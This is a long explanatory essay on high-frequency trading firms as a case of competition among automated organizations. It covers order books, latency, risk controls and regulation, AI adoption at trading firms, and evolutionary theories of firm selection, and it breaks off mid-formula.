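# High-frequency trading firms as a case of competition among automated organizations

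## What high-frequency trading firms do

High-frequency trading (HFT) firms use computer programs to buy and sell stocks, futures and other financial instruments within thousandths or millionths of a second of a change in the market. They trade with their own money and in very large volume, hold each position briefly, and keep their positions small compared with the amount they trade. They grew up alongside electronic exchanges from the late 1990s. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), put typical estimates of the HFT share of stock trading at half or more in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010).

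Software makes nearly all of the buying and selling decisions at HFT firms. These firms have been entering, failing, merging and growing since about 2000, in markets that record every trade. This makes them one of the few existing precedents for competition among firms run by AI agents, though how close a precedent is debatable.

### The order book

Most modern exchanges run an electronic order book, a computerized list of all standing offers to buy or sell a stock. Each offer has a price and a quantity, and it stays on the list until someone accepts it or the trader withdraws it. Suppose the highest price any buyer offers is $20.00 and the lowest price any seller asks is $20.01. The one-cent gap is the spread. Someone who wants shares immediately sends an order to buy at $20.01, and the exchange's computer matches it with the offers posted at that price. If several traders are waiting at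 the same price, whoever posted first trades first. The computer processes each order the instant it arrives, so being slightly earlier can decide who gets the trade (Aldridge 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*).

A firm can use the book in two ways. The first is market making, in which it posts standing offers both to buy and to sell and tries to earn the gap between their prices. Many exchanges also pay it a small rebate for each posted share that trades, funded by a fee on the other party. When the SEC described the system in 2010, US rules capped that fee at 0.3 cents a share. A market maker revises its offers constantly as prices move, and may cancel 90% or more of its orders, often within a second of posting them. Specialists on the trading floor used to do the same job by hand. They had privileges that other traders lacked and, in return, formal duties to the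 market. HFT firms mostly have neither the privileges nor the duties.

A firm takes liquidity when it trades immediately against an offer that someone else has posted. It pays the spread that a market maker earns, so it needs a reason to expect the price to move by more than the spread. The reason may be a mismatch between two related prices. For example, if a fund is selling for less than the stocks it holds, a firm can buy the fund, sell the stocks, and wait for the gap to close.

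In *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (2014), Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko found that many firms specialize. They studied the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index, using records from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator. Of 85 HFT firms, 28 took liquidity in less than a fifth of their trading, 18 did so in more than three fifths, and the other 39 fell in between. They then split each firm's gains and losses by time horizon for one month of trading. The firms that mostly posted offers tended to make money over stretches of up to 1,000 market transactions, which is under two minutes, and to lose it over longer ones. The specialist takers lost money at most of the short horizons and made it at longer ones within the day. This is roughly what one would expect, because a market maker collects the spread right away and loses later if the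 price moves against it, while a taker pays the spread first and profits later if its forecast is right.

### One trade that pays and one that does not

A market maker that starts with no shares of the stock above might offer to buy 100 at $20.00 and to sell 100 at $20.01. An investor sells it 100 shares for $2,000, and a few seconds later another investor buys 100 from it for $2,001. The firm again holds no shares and has earned $1. A rebate of 0.2 cents a share would add 40 cents over the two trades.

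Now suppose that good news lifts the price of stock-index futures, and the stock's best bid and offer are about to rise to $20.04 and $20.05. The market maker has not yet withdrawn its offer to sell 100 shares at $20.01. This offer is now a stale quote, meaning one whose price is out of date because of news. A faster firm, whose program watches the futures price, buys the 100 shares. The market maker did not own the shares it sold and must buy them back at $20.05, for a total loss of $4. The faster firm can sell its shares at $20.04 and make $3 before fees.

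Leaving rebates aside, the market maker needs four good rounds to pay for one stale quote. If a share *p* of its rounds end badly, its average result per round in dollars is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 1 − 5*p*,

which is positive only while *p* stays below one in five. The firm can widen its spread, so that each good round earns more, but then it loses business to anyone who quotes a better price. Or it can lower *p* by withdrawing stale quotes sooner. Traders call the practice of hitting them "sniping", and the sniper and the market maker are racing to reach the same offer, one to accept it and the other to cancel it.

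### Latency and colocation

Latency is the time between a market event and a firm's reaction to it. It includes the time for the exchange to report the event, for the report to reach the firm, for the firm's program to choose a response, and for the new order to travel back. Light covers only about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so a firm with its computers across town loses tens of microseconds before its program can begin to respond. Exchanges therefore sell colocation, which lets a trading firm place its own servers close to the machine that matches orders. They also sell direct data feeds.

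After studying American futures, the same economists and one new co-author studied Swedish stocks in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017), using the Swedish financial regulator's records for 25 large stocks from 2010 to 2014. They measured latency as the time between someone accepting a firm's posted offer and the same firm accepting someone else's, counting only cases in the same stock, on the same exchange and within a second. They estimated each firm's best reaction time as the value that only its quickest 0.1% of reactions beat. The fastest firm's time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

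The average reaction time across all the HFT firms hardly changed, staying near 25 milliseconds (25,000 microseconds), and the slowest firms took around half a second. Only about half of the firms reacted at close to the leading speed. Even half a second is quick by human standards, but the firms' speeds vary so much that "high frequency" does not describe a single way of trading.

### Two ways to define an HFT firm

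There is no official definition to fall back on. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) described the term as a broad one that lacked a precise legal or regulatory meaning. The SEC had declined to pick a definition four years earlier and listed five traits that people usually attribute to these firms:

- very fast programs for creating and sending orders
- colocation and direct data feeds
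- very short holding periods
- many orders that the firm cancels soon after sending them
- little or nothing left in hand at the end of the day

A researcher who wants to count firms needs something sharper, and the two studies by Baron and colleagues took different routes.

Baron and colleagues classified firms in the American futures data each month by how they traded. To qualify as a high-frequency trading (HFT) firm, a firm had to trade more than 5,000 contracts, worth about $250 million at the time, on its median active day. Its position at the close had to be under 5% of its own volume that day, and the gap between its highest and lowest positions during the day had to be under 10%. The economists also excluded firms active on fewer than ten days in a month. The average HFT firm in their sample traded 36,000 contracts a day, so a firm of that size had to end a typical day holding fewer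 than 1,800 contracts and keep its position within a range of fewer than 3,600. "Firm" here means a trading account, and a few companies had more than one.

Baron and colleagues identified HFT firms in Sweden by how the firms described themselves. They took the members of a European lobby group for firms that trade their own money and added any company whose website presented fast trading on its own account as its main business. Of the resulting 25 firms, they kept the 16 that traded at least 10 million kronor (roughly a million dollars) on 50 days or more. The other nine made up only 0.13% of HFT volume. The researchers counted each corporation as one firm, however many accounts it had.

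The two rules would not select the same firms. The median Swedish firm ended the day with a position equal to 13% of its volume, far above the American limit of 5%, so at least half of the sixteen would probably have failed the American test. The economists checked their Swedish list with a behavioural test and got almost the same firms, but they set the closing limit at 30%. Self-description can instead miss firms that trade at high frequency but don't say so on their websites. Hudson River Trading, one of the best-known firms, now calls itself a "multi-asset class quantitative trading firm", so a researcher searching for "high-frequency" could miss it.

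### A firm that left without dying

Misha Malyshev, who had run high-frequency trading at the investment firm Citadel, founded the Chicago firm Teza Technologies in 2009. According to Teza's *Who we are*, the firm traded only internal money until 2015. *HFT firm Teza said to be eyeing prop trading retreat*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that Teza was at times among the top three firms in the part of the US Treasury market where dealers trade with one another. Teza gives its reaction time in 2016 as 190 nanoseconds, less than a fifth of a microsecond, and calls that the quickest in the industry.

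By then Teza was building a fund for outside investors. It had also begun work in 2014 on slower signals, which are forecasts that take longer to pay off and so require it to hold positions longer. In March 2017 the Houston trading firm Quantlab (2017) announced that it had bought technology and intellectual property from Teza and was taking on about 20 technologists, researchers and operations staff. Teza now trades futures, stocks and options as a quantitative fund manager, with Malyshev still as chief executive.

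Teza is no longer an HFT firm under either definition. Longer holding periods would push a firm like Teza over the limits on closing and intraday positions, and its website now describes high-frequency trading as something it used to do. The company never closed, and no rival took it over. If its own figure for 2016 is right, there is no sign that it left high-frequency trading because it was too slow. It changed its methods, and some of the old methods went to Quantlab along with the staff.

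This complicates any count of exits. A market exit occurs when a firm trades a given stock or contract for the last time, though it may keep trading others. Firm death occurs when the company stops being an independent organization, through closure or takeover. Neither study measured firm death. In the futures data, Baron and colleagues dated exit from an account's last trade of any kind in the contract, so an account that slowed down and was no longer classed as HFT was not counted as an exit while it kept trading. In the Swedish data, Baron and colleagues dated exit separately for each stock and excluded the two mergers in their sample.

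### The industry's rise

High-frequency trading (HFT) firms had little room to operate while people on a trading floor handled most orders. Electronic trading came first to stocks listed on NASDAQ, and some firms that specialize in it predate the term "high-frequency trading". Quantlab has traded since 1998, according to a company statement in Next Finance's *Quantlab Announces Acquisition of* (2017). Regulation also helped, and in a letter to the SEC, Hudson River Trading (2010) credited fifteen years of the agency's actions with opening the US stock markets to more participants. One of those actions, a 2005 rule, ended the protection of slow, manual price quotes against faster trading elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened its quotes to fully automated trading in October 2006. According to the SEC, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% to 25%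 between January 2005 and October 2009, and the average time to fill a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7. Daily trades in those stocks rose from 2.9 million in 2005 to 22.1 million in 2009, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. By the late 2000s, according to Aldridge, HFT firms had taken over market making on most exchanges.

*The "kind" trading firm paying $1m to graduates* (McMurray, 2026) names Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading as the "Big Three" of electronic trading. Optiver, IMC, Flow Traders, Susquehanna and Virtu are also prominent, and all five traded in Stockholm at some point between 2010 and 2014. Several of these companies have moved some way from the original model. McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* describes a shift from special-purpose chips that save time towards machine learning,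 with firms now competing on how much computing power they own. Jane Street lost $15 billion in July 2026, according to *Jane Street's big white men with sparse LinkedIn profiles* (Butcher, 2026). A firm that kept its positions small and closed nearly all of them every evening would find it hard to lose that much in a month, so Jane Street, the largest of these companies, is probably only partly an HFT firm.

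## Which decisions algorithms make and which people make

Trading firms automate some decisions more than others. The most frequent decisions concern single orders: whether to buy, sell, or change or withdraw a quote. Someone also has to choose which strategies to run and how much each may risk. Developing new strategies requires deciding what to study and what to test. Managers and owners decide what the company spends money on and whether it buys, sells or closes a business.

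Beyond single orders, people still make most of the decisions, though machine learning has begun to blur the line in research.

### Single orders

Most order decisions happen too fast for a person to make. The fastest firm that Baron and colleagues measured in Sweden reacted in 10 microseconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second to press a button after seeing a light, which is 20,000 times as long. But the slowest firms took half a second, which an alert person could match, so reaction times alone do not prove that software was making those firms' decisions.

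Trading volume is better evidence, at least for one company. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), filed before it sold shares to the public, the New York market maker Virtu Financial reported 151 employees at the end of 2013 and an average of 3.2 million trades a day in the first quarter of 2014. That is about 21,000 trades a day for each employee, including lawyers and accountants, or one every 1.4 seconds over an eight-hour day. At the 90% cancellation rate mentioned earlier, Virtu would have sent roughly seven orders a second per employee.

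According to Virtu Financial's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), the firm's software posted offers to buy and sell more than 10,000 securities and other instruments, often revising them many times a second. For each order, it searched for the best available combination of prices and chose where to send the order. After a trade, it entered the result in the company's records and checked those records against the exchange's. So Virtu had automated much of the office work as well as the trading.

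Virtu had grown to about 1,027 employees by February 2026, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025. By then it had bought two other companies and ran a large business handling orders for clients, with sales traders for the large or complicated ones. The increase in staff therefore does not mean that people had taken market making back from the software.

### Strategies and risk limits

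A trading strategy at such a firm is a program together with its settings, such as which stocks it trades and how large a position it may build up. Virtu's 2014 draft gives an unusually detailed account of how the company stopped a strategy that misbehaved. Every message leaving the trading system first passed through a series of preset checks, which Virtu called "lockdowns" and which its traders could not change. If a strategy broke one of the limits, the risk system

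1. froze the strategy
2. cancelled all of its open orders
3. blocked any further orders from it
4. alerted the staff.

Software could shut off a strategy without human approval, but the strategy then stayed off until a member of the company's Risk Committee reset it by hand. The committee consisted of the chief risk officer, senior managers, technologists, traders and compliance officers, and it approved all risk settings.

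A strategy also went into lockdown if it earned more than its preset maximum, presumably because an unexpected profit can mean that a program is doing something its designers did not intend. Virtu Financial acknowledged that lockdowns could cost it money when markets were very volatile and that the checks added some latency, but it accepted both to limit its losses.

Virtu had a reason to look careful because it was preparing to sell shares, but companies can be sued for misleading investors in a listing document. The system it described also seems to have lasted. Virtu's report for 2025 still describes lockdowns that require a manual reset, though it now says only certain controls trigger them. Its trading models also have limits on the size of each position and exposure to any one sector, and strategies reduce their own positions when they reach a limit. Traders and risk managers watch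 the models continuously, and an operations team monitors the systems 24 hours a day, five days a week.

People at this level mostly make decisions in advance or after something has gone wrong. They set the limits, watch for trouble and decide whether to restart a strategy, but they do not approve its orders one at a time.

### Legal controls on trading software

US law requires some of these checks. The main provision is Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, which the SEC set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to registered brokers and dealers that send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading venue. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, these include companies trading their own money, and the checks must run automatically before an order reaches the market. A trading firm that reaches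 the exchange through a broker has to pass the broker's checks.

The software must block orders that appear to be mistakes, exceed preset financial limits, or involve securities that the firm or its customer may not trade. Only people the broker has approved may have access to the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive a report of each trade immediately. The SEC's rule places these measures under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a broker generally cannot leave the checks to a customer.

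Rules assign several duties to named people. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, explains in *Market Access Rule* that a firm's chief executive must certify its controls every year. A separate rule requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register with FINRA. FINRA's list of recent failings includes firms that let an exchange set the financial limits on their orders without taking part in the decision.

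The European Union has similar requirements under its MiFID II directive, which took effect in January 2018. According to Virtu Financial's summary, the directive imposes technical and organizational requirements on firms that trade by algorithm, including further rules on checks before each trade. Firms must be able to cancel their open orders at once in an emergency. Market makers such as Virtu's Irish subsidiary must post firm quotes at competitive prices. Exchanges must, among other things, limit how many orders a firm may send for each trade it makes.

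The directive also covers access through a broker. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access must monitor their trading and prevent them from exceeding preset trading and credit limits, as described in Markets Media's *Market Access Rule the Critical Test for Compliance*, an article from before the directive applied. The article also notes that it is hard to make these checks thorough without slowing down orders.

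Under both sets of rules, one program checks another's orders, and people are responsible for the limits it applies. High-frequency trading would be impossible if a person had to approve each order, and neither set of rules requires this. These rules do not prevent every failure. The US rule was already in force in 2012, when faulty software nearly bankrupted Knight Capital within an hour.

### Research and the use of AI

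At Virtu Financial in 2014, people devised and wrote the trading strategies, and software tested them. The company's own engineers developed all of its core software and used automated tools to test new versions before release. Virtu told investors that it could test and deploy new strategies quickly and at little extra cost.

Machine learning shifts some decisions from people to programs. In a strategy written by hand, a person might decide how far a stock's quote should move when the futures price rises by a given amount. With machine learning, the researcher chooses the data, the type of model and the goal, and a program works out how far the quote should move from past trading. A model may combine thousands of such relationships, and the researcher may not be able to explain why it produced a particular order.

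Trading firms are investing heavily in this approach. McMurray reports that firms train their own language models to find useful signals in messy data, and machine learning specialists use these alongside statistical methods to build trading models. The British firm XTX Markets says it has more than 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips used to train AI models, up from 20,000 in 2024. Jane Street says it has tens of thousands, and has signed two cloud-computing contracts reportedly worth a total of $19 billion. Such firms' spending on computing power has grown as much as 20-fold in four years, according to an estimate in Sina Finance's *简街等高频交易商已不仅限于拼速度 还要“豪赌”算力以防淘汰* (2026), a Chinese article on the computing race.

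The firms are also hiring researchers. Optiver and Hudson River Trading are building AI laboratories, and Jane Street has separate internships for machine learning research and engineering. Hedge funds are doing the same, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* (2026).

These figures need some caution, because many come from the firms' own websites and job advertisements. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) attributes much of the firms' new openness to the need to recruit AI specialists, whom the leading AI laboratories also want. A firm that is recruiting has a reason to make its computers sound impressive. We also can't infer much from a firm's computing power about who decides which ideas to pursue and which models to trust with money.

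There is less public evidence on AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Robinson's best example from a large market maker is a management tool at Citadel Securities. It reads project reports, staff messages, meeting notes and code changes, and flags internal projects that may be heading for trouble. Some agents specialize in parts of the material and others review their findings. The company tested the system on past records of projects that managers had rated as healthy. Of every 100 projects the system flagged, 18 got a worse rating within three months, compared with 10 of every 100 it did not flag. The warnings were somewhat informative, but most flagged projects kept their good rating, so a manager would still have to look into each case.

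Two Sigma, an investment firm that Virtu names among its possible competitors in market making, keeps a register of its AI agents that lists each agent's owner, its purpose and the tools it can use. In a talk, John Feminella, a senior technologist there, argued that an agent that puts software into live use needs closer scrutiny than one that summarizes support requests. He was speaking for himself and did not establish how much freedom the firm gives its agents in practice. At Bridgewater, a hedge fund rather than an HFT firm, agents suggest research questions and supply evidence, and investors decide which questions to pursue. This system shows how agents can take over part of the search for ideas without choosing the trades.

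Traders expect agents that trade for themselves to be "a long way off", citing the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). The article mainly concerns asset managers. Relationships matter less to an HFT firm, which does much of its trading on exchanges without dealing with anyone personally, but the danger of a rogue agent matters at least as much, since a fast program can do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

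Large language models are also too slow to compete in the fastest races for a stale quote, because they take far longer than 10 microseconds to produce an answer. A model could more easily write or test the small, fast program that does compete. AI agents at HFT firms are therefore more likely to take over decisions in research and management than decisions about individual orders. None of the accounts above describes an agent that chooses strategies or raises risk limits by itself, but trading firms keep their methods secret, so some may have gone further than they have said.

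### Capital and ownership

Software moves a firm's money from moment to moment. A strategy ties up capital when it buys shares and frees some when it reaches a limit and sells. But people decide how much money the strategies have to work with, which businesses to enter and what equipment to buy. Virtu Financial reports that its management allocates resources between market making and the business that handles clients' orders.

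A very small group makes the largest decisions at Virtu. An entity controlled by the family of its founder, Vincent Viola, who spent his career in trading, held about 87.1% of the votes at the end of 2025. Some of the entity's shares carry ten votes each. The family therefore controls the election of directors and any merger or sale of the company. Ownership has been similarly concentrated since Virtu prepared to go public, when it expected its founder's group to hold about 93% of the votes.

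People make the rare decisions that can change what kind of business a firm is. Virtu made two significant acquisitions between 2017 and 2019, while its software must have made billions of order decisions. Teza decided to leave high-frequency trading and raise money from outside investors, a decision that a program for trading Treasury bonds in nanoseconds has no way of making.

### Whether automated orders make an automated firm

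One could object that HFT firms automate only their lowest-level work. The software does work that clerks and floor traders used to do, and it follows strategies that people devised. If a firm fails because it chose the wrong market or spent too much on equipment, people made the mistake. On this view, HFT firms are groups of people competing with very fast tools, and calling them automated organizations exaggerates what the tools do.

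A 1993 experiment gives the objection some support. As Aldridge recounts, the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated a market in which traders made random offers but could not trade at a loss. The market captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as one with human traders did. Market rules can therefore produce good results even when the traders have almost no intelligence, so competence in placing orders is weak evidence that software could run the rest of a company.

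The number and speed of decisions also matter. Virtu reported that 49.6% of its trades in early 2014 were not profitable, yet it had only one losing day in the 1,278 trading days from the start of 2009 to the end of February 2014. Its trading income in 2013, by its own adjusted measure, was $414.5 million, or about $1.6 million per trading day. At 3.2 million trades a day, this comes to about 50 cents a trade.

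A simplified calculation shows why volume is so valuable. Suppose that the result of each trade typically varies by $100 around an average gain of 50 cents, and that the trades are independent of one another. Chance variation in the day's total, measured by its standard deviation, is then

$100 × √3,200,000 ≈ $179,000,

which is small next to the expected gain of $1.6 million. A losing day would be extraordinarily unlikely. A person making 100 such trades a day would expect to gain $50, with a standard deviation of $1,000, and would lose money on about 48% of days. Virtu's trades were not really independent, because many can lose together when a market moves. The company credited its record to the variety of its markets and to its risk controls. Still, a business that earns so little on each trade needs far more trades than its staff could make by hand.

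Evidence from Sweden supports the same conclusion. Baron and colleagues found that the fastest firms earned more in total than other HFT firms but no more per krona traded. They earned more because their software caught more trading opportunities. The level of decision-making that the objection treats as routine therefore accounts for part of the difference between high and low earners.

Speed also limits human supervision. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Research that Aldridge cites found that HFT firms did not start the crash but made it worse as standing offers disappeared from the market. People had written the strategies and set the limits, but had little time to reconsider either while prices were falling.

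"Largely automated" is therefore a fair description of how these firms trade, but not of how they are governed, since the objection is right that people steer them. The claim that the software merely carries out human instructions is less convincing. It was a reasonable description of Virtu's hand-written strategies in 2014, but it fits less well when a model has learned its trading rules from data and no one at the firm can fully explain them.

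## Selection, adaptation and imitation among trading firms

Suppose the average speed of trading in a stock rises over a year. The cause may be selection, in which fast firms took business from slow ones, or slow ones stopped trading the stock, and no firm changed its own speed. It could also be adaptation, in which firms already in the market rewrote their programs or bought better equipment. Imitation is a kind of adaptation in which a firm speeds up by copying a rival. It spreads one firm's discovery to others and so shrinks the advantage that selection depends on.

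Whether selection or adaptation caused a change matters even when the average across firms is the same. Under pure selection, the surviving firms have whatever traits the market rewards, even if none of their managers knows why, while under adaptation the outcome also depends on what managers notice and can change.

### Survival without foresight

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian argued that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot maximize profit, as economists at the time usually assumed firms did. Each option has a range of possible outcomes, the ranges overlap, and the option with the higher average may also have the larger possible loss. He suggested looking at firms' results instead of their motives, because firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their reasoning.

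Alchian's illustration was a crowd of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so eventually everyone still driving is on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol moves to another road, different travellers keep going, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed route. Something similar may have happened in US stock trading after 2005, when slow manual quotes lost their legal protection. Electronic traders such as Quantlab already traded in the way the new rule favoured, and Alchian's argument applies whether or not they had foreseen it.

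In this account, a firm only has to be better than its actual rivals. As Alchian put it, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". This is almost literally true of the race for a stale quote, where a firm that reacts in 20 microseconds wins if its fastest rival needs 30 and loses if that rival needs 10.

Alchian also warned against inferring skill from long survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its players are tied again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand years. Twenty years of survival is therefore weak evidence of a trading firm's skill unless one knows how many firms started and how much risk each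 took.

### How long luck takes to average out

Trading firms differ from Borel's gamblers in the number of bets they make and in having, they hope, a small edge on each one. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, give a formula for how long it takes to distinguish an edge from luck. It uses the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, normally stated per year. If one strategy's true ratio is higher than another's by Δ*S*, then an observer who wants a difference of *s* standard deviations needs about

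(*s* / Δ*S*)² years

of results. Buying and holding the main US stock index has a ratio of about 0.5. A fund with a ratio of 0.6 is 20% better, but confirming this with two standard deviations would take (2 / 0.1)² = 400 years. Competition among ordinary funds can hardly select for skill at that rate.

By contrast, the high-frequency trading firm Virtu had one losing day in 1,278, which would correspond to an annual ratio of about 50 if its daily results followed a bell curve. Firms with ratios that high could well differ by 2 or 10. A gap of 2 would take a year to confirm and a gap of 10 about two weeks.

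The formula assumes independent returns and an unchanging market, and neither assumption is quite true. It also doesn't account for disasters that have not happened yet. Knight Capital's results before August 2012 contained no sign of the losses that nearly bankrupted it within an hour. So selection among these firms can probably reward everyday trading skill within months but would take much longer to reward caution about rare failures.

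### What a firm keeps from one year to the next

Selection has a lasting effect only if successful firms stay roughly as they were. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that firms retain their routines, meaning their regular ways of doing things, from setting prices to deciding what to research. In their models, selection and adaptation operate together. Profitable firms invest and grow while unprofitable ones shrink, and firms with poor results also search for better routines, either by inventing them or by copying other firms.

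The comparison with biology is loose. Firms do not have offspring in the usual sense, so growth has to stand in for reproduction, and firms look for improvements on purpose, whereas genetic mutation is random. Alchian treated imitation, by which a successful trait passes from one firm to another, as the counterpart of heredity, while Nelson and Winter put more weight on a firm's resemblance to its own past.

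Some routines at an HFT firm are programs. Others, such as Virtu's procedure for restarting a frozen strategy, are half software and half the habits of a few people. The software half is much easier to reproduce. A shop that opens a second branch has to train new staff, who will do things slightly differently, whereas a trading firm can run an identical program in a hundred more stocks the same day. The program may not make money in those stocks, however, and the code usually doesn't include the judgment about when to switch it off.

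### Why firms may change too slowly

In Nelson and Winter's account, firms in trouble can search for a way out. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman doubted that most organizations manage this. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), they listed obstacles to change, including money already spent on equipment and specialized staff, incomplete information, internal politics, and legal barriers to entering new fields. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they went further and argued that selection can favour the firms least able to adapt. Customers and investors prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do, and the stable structures that help with both also make an organization hard to change.

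Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll later derived a formal version in *The evolution of inertia* (2004). Their main theorem is that median inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations, meaning one that no new organizations join. The effect gets stronger as organizations become more intricate and opaque, and trading firms with millions of lines of interlocking code seem to fit that description. But their population is not closed, because new firms with no old systems to protect have kept entering.

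Hannan and Freeman's argument about inertia concerns an organization's core features, such as its goals, basic technology and choice of market, so the daily adjustments trading firms make to their programs do not refute it. They also defined organizations' inertia relative to how fast their environment changes. Teza changed its core features when it gave up high-frequency trading, which took about three years. That is quick for a company changing its line of work, but the best reaction time in Swedish stocks fell by more than four fifths between 2010 and 2014, and a firm that needed three years to respond to a change like that would have been too late. Teza's change is also known because it succeeded, and firms that tried the same thing and collapsed have left fewer web pages.

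### Strategies as competing populations

In *Market force, ecology and evolution* (1998), the physicist Doyne Farmer applied the idea of selection to trading strategies rather than firms. He compared a strategy to a species and the capital invested in it to the size of the species' population. Selection is then the movement of capital towards some strategies and away from others. Farmer was writing partly from experience at Prediction Company, a trading firm where computers made all the trading decisions, using programs the firm had developed by trial and error.

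What makes the comparison useful is that strategies, like species, can exhaust what they live on. Suppose that a price will predictably rise by an amount π, and that every unit of capital *c* spent on exploiting the rise reduces it by *k*. In simplified form, Farmer's expression for the profit is

(π − *kc*) × *c*,

which is largest when *c* = π / 2*k*. At that point half of the predictable rise remains. A trader who understands this stops there. One who keeps reinvesting pushes the profit down to zero.

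Imitation reduces the total profit from a pattern. If *N* traders find the same pattern and each maximizes its own profit, each commits π / ((*N* + 1)*k*), and together they leave 1/(*N* + 1) of the original rise. Nine traders leave a tenth of it, and their combined profit is 36% of what one trader would have made alone. They would all earn more if they agreed to commit less, but each could then gain by breaking the agreement. Imitation is therefore a greater threat to a trading firm than to a firm whose rivals adopt its accounting software.

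The simplified formula also means that a very profitable strategy may not grow. A firm that knows the strategy's limits will pay out the profits or invest them elsewhere. Measuring selection by growth will then underrate the strategy.

Scholl and colleagues simulated a market with three strategies. Value investors bought shares that looked cheap relative to dividends, trend followers bought whatever had been rising, and noise traders bought and sold largely at random. Each strategy's returns depended on how much money was following it and the other two. Value investing and trend following both earned lower returns as more money followed them. On average the market drifted towards a point where all three strategies earned about 2% a year, but random fluctuations kept moving it away. After 200 simulated years, the division of wealth was often more than 20% away from what it would be at that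 point. The link between a strategy's returns and the money following it and its rivals probably applies to HFT firms too, but the slow pace of adjustment should not be assumed to, because the model works in daily steps and contains no market makers.

In *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004), the economist Andrew Lo defines species as groups of market participants who behave alike, such as pension funds, individual investors, market makers and hedge funds. Participants learn rules of thumb by trial and error, and a rule that worked in one period can become harmful in the next. A group grows while profits are available and shrinks when competition has used them up.

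### Firm, strategy or algorithm

These writers disagree about what is being selected. For Alchian it is mainly the firm, for Hannan and Freeman it is organizations and their general forms, for Nelson and Winter it is routines, and for Lo it is groups of people. For Farmer it is the strategy, which he described as an algorithm that changes with experience. A fully automated trader's strategy and its algorithm are therefore nearly the same thing.

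Whether one studies firms or programs affects how one classifies an event. When managers at a trading firm move money from an old program to a new one, the firm has adapted. At the level of programs, the same decision is selection, because neither program has changed but the new one now trades more. Teza's sale to Quantlab looks like adaptation by one firm and acquisition by another, while some of the algorithms only changed owners. A takeover can likewise end a firm's independence but leave its strategies running.

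The right unit depends on the question. The firm is the natural unit for studying which companies will exist in ten years. But counting firms can miss most of the change in trading behaviour, since a single firm may run hundreds of strategies and replace them without any outward sign.

### How traits pass between firms

Staff take methods with them when they change jobs, as Teza's founder presumably did when he left Citadel. Quantlab took on some of Teza's staff as well as its technology, which suggests that the code was worth less without people who understood it. Takeovers transfer more people, programs and routines at once, although the buyer may then shut down much of what it bought.

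Equipment spreads more easily than methods. Exchanges sell colocation to any firm that will pay, and suppliers sell similar chips and network links to competitors. Swedish firms that paid for better colocation became faster, but an upgrade that any firm can buy gives an advantage only while some rivals lack it. Once they all have it, the market is faster, but the ranking of firms by speed may return to what it was.

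A firm can also try to learn from its rivals' orders, but public order books generally do not name the trader, and a strategy's orders reveal little about the forecast behind them. Even so, Alchian thought that some innovation came from firms that tried to imitate a success, got it slightly wrong, and ended up with something better.

Trading firms work hard to keep their methods from spreading. They restrict access to code and often let researchers see only part of the firm's methods. They also commonly pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months or longer under non-compete terms. Markets change quickly enough that what a former employee knows may lose most of its value within a year.

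Criminal law can also keep employees from taking code to a new firm. In 2009 a programmer at Goldman Sachs copied part of the bank's high-frequency trading code as he was leaving for a job at Teza. Prosecutors charged him but not Teza. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), holding that the federal statutes did not cover his conduct. Congress amended one of those statutes the same year, and New York's highest court upheld his separate conviction under state law in 2018.

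These barriers affect strategies more than hardware. Imitation should therefore even out differences in equipment fairly soon, and leave differences in forecasting for longer.

### Splitting a change into selection and adaptation

Given the right records, one can estimate how much of a change came from selection. Suppose firm A reacts in 10 milliseconds and firm B in 2, and each does half of the trading. The average reaction time, weighted by market share, is 6 milliseconds. A year later A has cut its time to 6 milliseconds, but its share has fallen to 30%. The new average is

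0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2 milliseconds,

a drop of 2.8. To find the part due to selection, keep both firms at their original speeds and change only the shares. The average would then have been 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so selection accounts for a drop of 1.6. The other 1.2 is A's own improvement of 4 milliseconds, weighted by its final share of 30%.

In general, if firm *i* starts with share *s* and trait *x* and ends with share *s*′ and trait *x*′, the change in the average is

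Σ (*s*′ − *s*) *x* + Σ *s*′ (*x*′ − *x*),

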